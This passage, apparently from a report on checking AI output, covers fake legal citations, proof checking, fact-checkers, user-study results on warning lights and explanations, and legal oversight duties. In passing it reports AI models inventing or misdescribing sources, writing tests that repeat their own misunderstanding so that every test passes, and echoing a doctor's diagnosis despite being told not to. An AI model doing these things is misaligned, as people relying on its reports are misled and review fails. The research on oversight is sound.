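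A flag does not prove that a model invented the case. Sobel, Liu and Park studied millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before lawyers had generative AI. At that rate, a brief with 50 citations would contain about three defective ones even if no model was used. A lawyer who gets no match should search for the parties' names, the court and the year before concluding that the case is fictitious.

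The second condition takes longer to test because someone has to find the passage and read enough around it. A search for the word "exception" in *Bowles* would turn up relevant passages because the Court explained why it would not make one. A reader who stopped at the search results could easily think the case supported the memo.

Merely opening relevant pages can be of little help, as an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) shows in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and recorded which web pages each person opened. People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This was a hard test of searching, because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer to each question. One question was which non-primate animals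 first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot sometimes gave Asian elephants. A page confirming that elephants recognise themselves would seem to support the chatbot, but would not show that they were first.

Even a careful reading of the right passage can miss later changes, such as a court overturning the decision or a journal retracting the study. Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Hicks recommends a commercial one until Free Law Project finishes its free version. The source may also be wrong, which a reader can discover only from other evidence.

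### Recalculating and running code

Recalculating catches arithmetic errors but not wrong inputs. If the lawyer counts 30 days from 10 March, she gets 9 April, the same date as in the memo, even though the starting date is wrong. She should take the inputs from the original documents (here, the court's record of the judgment), not from the answer she is checking.

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs someone tries. Suppose a model writes a program that adds 30 days to the date of a judgment. It passes a test in which a judgment on 3 March should give a deadline of 2 April, but it doesn't apply another federal rule, which moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day. Thirty days is four weeks and two days, so the program gives a weekend deadline whenever the court enters judgment on a Thursday or Friday. If judgments were spread evenly over the working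 week, three randomly chosen test dates would all miss the fault 22% of the time (0.6³). Someone who knew the rule could find the fault by testing one Thursday or Friday judgment.

People often ask the model to write both the program and its tests. If the model has misunderstood the task, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and every test will then pass. GPT-5's repeated misreading of "colleagues" in Cunha and Macedo's experiment could go undetected this way. At least some of the expected results need to come from the person who set the task or from a worked example in an official document.

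### Machine-checking a proof

Mathematicians can use a much stricter check. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The program rejects a proof with gaps, whether a person or a model wrote it and however persuasive it sounds.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That left about 400 that a mathematician had to verify by reading. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

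Three out of 722, or 0.4%, were withdrawn within a day, but that share can't serve as the error rate for the whole release. A sign error is easy to miss in a long written argument because every later line may follow correctly from the faulty one. A proof checker would normally reject the faulty line.

The checker doesn't verify that the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant. If a definition leaves out a case, or the formal version includes an extra assumption, the proof may be flawless but solve an easier problem. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. That usually takes far less reading than checking the proof, which is why machine-checking saves so much work. The code must also be complete, since Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with a placeholder, although it issues a warning for these.

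Few professional questions allow a check this strong. No program can derive from axioms whether a restriction on advertising goes further than necessary, or whether a patient's fatigue is a side effect.

### Why a citation is not proof

A model without a search tool generates a case name, volume and page number the same way it generates any other text, so they may not match a real case. Newer systems often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them. This makes invented sources much less likely, but the search can return the wrong document or an outdated one, and the model can still misdescribe a good one.

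Yazan and colleagues' chatbot could search the web and linked to its sources. Some links did not work, so the researchers regenerated answers until all the links worked. The wrong answers therefore also came with working links. Participants hardly used the links. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

A citation can make an answer more convincing. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, though their trust typically fell once they looked the references up.

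In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools searched legal databases before answering, but they still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The percentages refer to questions, so they don't give the share of citations that were wrong. The researchers wrote many of the questions to be difficult, and the products have changed since.

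Newer evidence suggests that the remaining errors are harder to see. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which models wrote briefs based on real cases. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The test measured different things from the earlier work, so its results don't replace the 17% to 33% figure. A citation check can't detect that a brief concedes the client's best argument if every case it cites is real and valid, so Hicks leaves that review to a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

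### Automated fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker follows much the same procedure as the lawyer. A model splits a text into claims, software searches for evidence on each one, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested such a system in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and found that it agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When they examined 100 of the disagreements, they found that the software was right in 76.

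The 72% therefore understates the software's accuracy. If the software and the raters were both right whenever they agreed, the software was right on about 93% of claims. The true figure is probably lower, because both could make the same mistake. Most of the claims were simple facts that a web search could settle. Current systems use much stronger models.

The results of Kohli's panel and the contract test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that judging whether a passage supports a claim is still difficult for models. A fact-checker built on Gemini 3.5 Flash would probably have repeated that model's wrong answers about contracts no matter how many times someone ran it.

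Checking whether a source exists is much easier to automate because it only requires a database match. But the results are hard to interpret because people also write defective citations. Sobel, Liu and Park found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI became common, and they conclude that it is remarkably difficult to tell a model's inventions from human mistakes on a large scale. The distinction matters less to someone reviewing a single brief, because the citation needs correcting either way.

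Some people check a chatbot's answer by asking a second chatbot. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more AI sources were more accurate overall. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers separately, they found a significant benefit only where the first chatbot had been right. The second opinion may have helped people accept right answers more than catch wrong ones. Participants chose whether to consult another AI, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

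### When people skip the check or stop halfway

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes, but a search of a legal database would have found no such case.

The English High Court dealt with two similar failures in its *Ayinde* ruling of June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. A solicitor would normally check that research, but here he and his client each seem to have relied on the other. The court reminded lawyers of their duty to check such research against authoritative sources.

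Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the welfare system. An academic had noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. The corrected version kept the original recommendations. The conclusions may have been sound, but readers could not confirm that from the original references.

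More recent cases show that a check can fail at later stages too. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm thought her AI tool was connected to the legal database Westlaw and checked its own citations. It wasn't connected, and nonexistent authorities ended up in eight court filings, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. A claim-by-claim record would have shown the missing check as an empty results column.

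A Quebec man representing himself in a dispute with his ex-wife consulted a lawyer, who told him that the cases he cited did not exist. He filed his arguments without removing the cases, and the Court of Appeal ordered him to pay her $1,000 (The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026)).

Corrections can also introduce or preserve errors, so each one needs to be checked as a new claim. Masnick (2026) reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more fake cases. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

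Experienced lawyers still make these mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary case to the High Court. A report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) says the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor's search returned text from a model, so it was not an outside check.

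### How common false citations are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It mostly leaves out mere allegations. The database held 116 cases in May 2025, according to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes.

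The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though some decisions probably reach the database late. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Fewer fake citations don't necessarily mean fewer errors, since courts and opponents can spot a nonexistent case more easily than a real one that a brief misdescribes.

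Counts also depend on which cases are included. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reached 100 UK cases in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". His total is small beside the millions of filings that Sobel, Liu and Park examined, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Neither source gives the chance that a particular unchecked citation is false, which depends on the model, the question and whether the tool searched a database.

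### Who checks

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. Of these users, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. But some who said they always verified it also admitted accepting the model's summaries uncritically. One participant checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear", a rule that would miss most well-written errors.

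News reports often say that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking it. The figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It is a share of employees, so it does not mean that 66% of answers go unchecked. Another common figure, that 35% of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, comes from Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a company survey of just over 1,000 employed Americans.

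*One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI, coincidentally also found a figure of 66%, the share of AI outputs that workers used unchanged or with minor edits. They substantially reworked or redid 5%. These figures measure editing rather than checking, since a person may verify a correct answer thoroughly and then change nothing.

Engineers report much more checking. In a survey by the calculator website Omni Calculator, nearly nine in ten of over 400 engineering professionals and students said they verified outputs before relying on them (Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026)). Engineers may be more careful, or their calculations may be easier to check than a general report. The surveys also asked different questions, so the gap doesn't measure a difference between professions.

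Yazan and colleagues recorded people's behavior instead of asking them about it. Of their 199 participants, 82 (41%) opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 (32%) on none. About a quarter checked some answers but not others. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how often people checked.

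Most participants therefore followed a fixed habit instead of focusing their checking on the doubtful answers. The setting probably encouraged checking, since every question came with a search button and participants knew a browser extension was recording the pages they opened. People busy at work might check less, although they might also have more at stake than the small payment participants got for a right answer.

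### How much a check is worth

A person who checks everything wastes time, and one who checks nothing eventually pays for a mistake. A simple calculation helps to decide between them. If *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss if someone acts on the error, and *d* the share of errors the check catches, the check is worth up to

*V* = *p* × *L* × *d*

If an answer has a 3% chance of error and an error would lose $20,000, a check that catches 80% of errors prevents an expected loss *V* of 0.03 × $20,000 × 0.8 = $480. For a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour, that justifies up to 96 minutes of checking. Reading the rule on appeals takes a few minutes, so she should clearly do it.

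The calculation assumes that she can correct an error before it causes the loss, and it leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly questioned 5% of correct claims and each false alarm cost $200 to resolve, the expected cost would be 0.97 × 0.05 × $200, or about $10, which leaves $470.

The claims most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth checking, as these invented figures show:

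| Claim | Chance of error | Loss | Errors caught | Check is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a meeting in a background summary | 10% | $100 | 90% | $9 |
| Deadline for an appeal | 3% | $20,000 | 80% | $480 |
| Dose of a dangerous drug | 1% | $1,000,000 | 95% | $9,500 |

The loss from a wrong answer should include harm to other people. A doctor who counted only her own legal costs would spend too little time checking the dose.

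The chance of error is usually the hardest number to estimate. The best guide is how often the same model has been wrong on similar questions that someone later checked. Agreement between runs can refine the estimate. In the finance test, the error rate was 6% for highly consistent answers and 34% for the rest. With the same $20,000 loss and 80% chance of catching an error, a check would be worth $960 for a consistent answer and $5,440 for an inconsistent one, so a check that takes a few minutes is justified even when the answer is consistent.

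Deciding when to stop checking can be harder. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, points out that people generally know when something they are writing is finished. Someone checking an answer doesn't know whether it contains an error, or what form one might take. Wilkins concludes from the burden of checking that AI is more trouble than it's worth, but that depends on how long the check takes compared with doing the work unaided. Reading a rule to confirm a deadline is quick, while confirming that a long memo has left nothing out may take as long as writing it.

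The formula offers a rough stopping point. If the first check finds nothing wrong, the chance that an error remains is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

For the appeal deadline, this is 0.006 / 0.976, or about 0.6%. A second check that also caught 80% of the remaining errors would be worth about $98, and a third about $20. These values apply only if each check can find what the previous one missed. Counting the days again from the same starting date would add almost nothing, but calling the court clerk to confirm when the court entered judgment could reveal that the starting date was wrong.

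## Procedures, displays and rules that get people to check

An outside check catches an error only if someone does it, and most of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked either every answer or none. Software designers have tried to change such habits by flagging doubtful answers, hiding the AI's answer until the user has given one, or showing sources beside it. Regulators and professional bodies have made people responsible for reviewing the AI answers they use. A measure that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones.

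### A traffic light for doubtful answers

A warning signal is meant to direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians who had taken a course in using ChatGPT or a similar model worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a numerical rating with a coloured light for each recommendation.

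According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software sets the light using the average of the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, errors in three of six cases lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials involved different physicians and models, and the confidence interval allows for anything from a very small benefit to almost full recovery.

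The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so physicians may have rejected more of the bad advice, made better use of the good advice, or both. Better use of good advice would not mean that they were less prone to automation bias. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have produced the gain.

Reading a colour takes a few seconds, so the main drawback of the light is likely to be false alarms, when a red light leads a physician to abandon a correct recommendation. Averaging can also hide a useful warning from one model's rating. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and the third at 40%, the average is 77% and the light is red. If the third model's rating is 60%, the average is 83% and the light is orange, despite the one low rating.

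If all three models share an error, they may all rate the wrong recommendation highly. The light will then be orange or even green, and a physician may trust the recommendation more than they would have without the light. Models from different companies often share errors, and in this trial GPT-5.1 rated advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The planted errors were probably easier to catch than real ones, because the researchers chose them and the rating models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes.

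A light can help physicians catch more errors overall but fewer of the errors that the rating models share. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The light is red for 60 of these, but the rating models make the same errors in the other 40. Without a light, physicians catch 30% of all errors. With it, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but become less careful elsewhere and catch only 10% of the rest. The total they catch rises from 30 to 46, while the number of shared errors they catch falls from 12 to 4. A hospital using such a light could look for shared errors by checking a random sample of the orange and green recommendations against outside sources.

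### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a requirement to consider an alternative. Doctors and pilots used them long before AI, according to the literature review in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

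In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. The rest had to either wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

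| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The "no AI" figure in the first row is for the same questions. Forcing functions reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. They did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions, calculated from the table, fell from about 72% to 67%. If these rates also held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 63% of the questions right with a forcing function and 66% without one.

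Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove a feature that was protecting users. The effects of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

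Professionals using a strong model may have less to gain from answering first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4. One group wrote their own assessment of each case, then pasted it into the system for a second opinion. The other group saw the AI's assessment first. The system could also show the two assessments side by side, point out where they differed and criticise each diagnosis.

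Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion after they had answered, and 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16).

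Answering first therefore brought no measurable gain in accuracy and may have reduced it. That makes sense when the model is better than the doctors, because they do better the more they follow it. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how well answering first protects doctors from bad advice. After seeing the AI's output, doctors in the second-opinion group scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

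Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds versus 631), but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

Everett and colleagues suggest that the system's design explains why doctors gained more than in the 2024 trial, where an ordinary chatbot made no significant difference to their scores. The two trials used the same cases, but only 8% of the doctors in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, so experience may account for part of the improvement.

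The doctors' answers also influenced the model. Across 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI gave a second opinion, compared with 3% when it went first. Instructing the model to disregard the doctor's answer did not always prevent this.

A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a diagnosis and give the model the case without it. If the two disagree, the doctor knows which findings to re-examine. If they agree, the model wasn't repeating the doctor's diagnosis, though both could still be wrong.

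### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which could help people notice a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them an AI's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

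Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. They judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation or none, and half the answers were again wrong.

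| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | Kim and colleagues |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | Kim and colleagues |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | Kim and colleagues |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | Kim and colleagues |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | Palod and colleagues |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | Palod and colleagues |
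| Case for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | Palod and colleagues |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | Palod and colleagues |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | Palod and colleagues |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both kinds. Adding sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With sources, people took about 11 seconds longer per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

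However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even those who opened a source got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People using a product with broken or irrelevant links would probably do worse, and the links might still make its answers look more credible.

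In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the model's full reasoning. Both groups accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The two-sided explanation mainly made people more sceptical, so they accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the full reasoning. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

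Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The groups given a two-sided explanation and no explanation differed by seven percentage points, a gap that chance alone would often produce with groups of that size. The result is worth testing again with more people, but it is weak support for redesigning a product.

The best display also depends on how often the model is right, and half the answers in both experiments were wrong. The two-sided case reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, compared with a one-sided case. If those effects stayed the same at other accuracy rates, the two-sided case would lead to more correct judgments only when the model was right less than about 64% of the time. By the same calculation, Kim and colleagues' participants would do better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the model was right less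 than about 57% of the time. Many current models are well above both thresholds on everyday questions. A display that makes people more sceptical can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Showing answers that disagree

Some explanations contain clues that the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and 83% when it was consistent. Many people evidently missed the contradiction or ignored it.

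Software can make a model's uncertainty more obvious by showing several runs side by side. Lee, Son and colleagues tested this in *One vs. Many* (2024) with 252 people and a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer and then read one, two or three passages, which they believed an AI assistant had written. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the subject without being able to look anything up.

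People who saw passages that disagreed had a lower opinion of the AI, but it is less clear that they became more accurate. Average scores on the three questions were similar whether the passages agreed or not. After the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct, which came first and other factors, disagreement slightly raised scores for people who read two passages and had no significant effect for those who read three.

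The number of people who changed their minds also suggests that disagreement mostly lowered trust. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer, among those whose first answer was different. For the mixed sets of three passages, the AI's answer is the one that two of the three gave.

| | Passages agreed | Two of three passages agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer was right | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |
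| AI's answer was wrong | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

Disagreement made people about 25 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The groups are small, but there is no sign that people became better at choosing between the answers. Some chose the majority answer, including one participant who was confident in the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

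These participants could not look anything up, so they had no way to settle the disagreement. A lawyer who sees one run give 30 days to appeal and another give 60 can read the rule. Showing her both runs might improve accuracy by prompting her to check, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. A display of conflicting answers would probably be more useful if it also linked to the source passage that could settle the conflict.

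### Conversational style and check buttons

The way a chatbot talks to people may also make them trust its answers more. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The chatbot was more conversational with some people than with others.

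People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that people normally expect machines to lack human intuition, and that a chatty style weakens this expectation. If they are right, a company can make users trust its chatbot more without making the answers more accurate.

The researchers also tested three ways of encouraging people to check. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had to click a button to check the answer against evidence before they could continue, and a third could click it if they wished. A fourth group had no warning or button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

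This fits Skitka's finding that printing "Verify" beside a directive did not reduce errors in the flight simulator. A button does much of the checking that a warning leaves entirely to the reader. But people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click the optional button, so their lower trust may not have come from what they read.

All the chatbot's answers were false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the buttons would also make people doubt true answers. How well a real button worked would depend on the quality of the evidence behind it, and one that checked answers against another model's output could confirm an error that both models shared. A compulsory check also takes time on every answer, including those where a mistake would hardly matter. Software could require it only for high-stakes claims such as doses and deadlines.

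### Legal and professional duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

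These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for stand-alone systems. The rules would normally cover a system designed to help judges research the law, but usually not a lawyer's use of a general chatbot to draft a memo for her own client.

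Awareness of automation bias may reduce some errors. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed fewer wrong directives but did not miss fewer events. An AI supplier could meet the awareness requirement with a similar explanation, but overseers might still miss whatever the system failed to flag.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, where the pairs worked together. But people who check separately can still make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading image.

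The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (July 2024) advises that lawyers who rely on a generative AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach their duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of the original contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract. Before filing anything in court, however, a lawyer must review the analysis and citations, correct any errors and make sure that no controlling authority is missing. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

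Sampling can save a lot of time, but a small sample gives limited assurance. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, because a tool with that error rate would get 30 in a row right about 5% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a missed clause could harm the client.

Court rules often impose the same duty without mentioning AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text. It dropped the proposal in 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Under official guidance in England and Wales, judges are personally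 responsible for material produced in their name and should check information from an AI tool before they use it.

In 2024 the US Federation of State Medical Boards advised that physicians remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. It said they should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. This is better than requiring reasons only for disagreement, which would make accepting the AI's answer the easier choice. But a physician can copy the AI's explanation into the patient's notes, so a written reason does not prove that the physician thought independently.

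US law on medical software also relies on explanations. It exempts some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that providing an explanation does not ensure such a review, since their participants accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. But those participants were laypeople answering general-knowledge questions, and physicians may be better at finding flaws in a medical argument.

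### Blame without better detection

Critics object that requiring a human reviewer often gives an organisation someone to blame without making errors easier to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A physician who has three minutes to approve each AI-written summary could be in this position, because the hospital saves time but the physician is responsible for any mistake in a summary they sign.

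In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt. The evidence on checking gives his argument considerable support. Holding pilots accountable did not significantly change how careful they were, and physicians with AI training still followed planted errors. When a model is very accurate, a reviewer who can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones can make the results worse.

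One reply is that responsibility gives people a reason to check. Pay and immediate feedback did make people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the threat of a penalty months later is much weaker feedback. Lawyers have kept filing invented cases despite well-publicised sanctions, and Charlotin attributes the recent decline mainly to better models and tools rather than punishment.

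Responsibility could have more effect if it fell on the organisation that sets the workload. A physician can't decide to see half as many patients, but a hospital that would have to pay for missed errors has a reason to allow more time or buy a better system. The AI Act goes some way towards this. It places duties on suppliers and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

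A named reviewer can also be valuable for reasons other than catching errors. Someone refused a loan needs a person who can hear an objection, look at new evidence and change the decision. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it does not justify telling the public that the person will catch the system's errors.

The most practical reply to the critics is to measure whether review works. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and record whether screeners notice them. A hospital or law firm could similarly plant known errors in some of the AI answers its staff review, then remove any they miss before someone acts on them. This would also give reviewers regular practice at finding errors that are otherwise rare.

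Such a test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers caught 30 out of 40, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The errors should resemble those the model makes, including the ones it repeats on every run, or the estimated detection rate will be too high. The organisation also has to record how often reviewers reject correct answers, because someone who objected to everything would catch all 40 errors.
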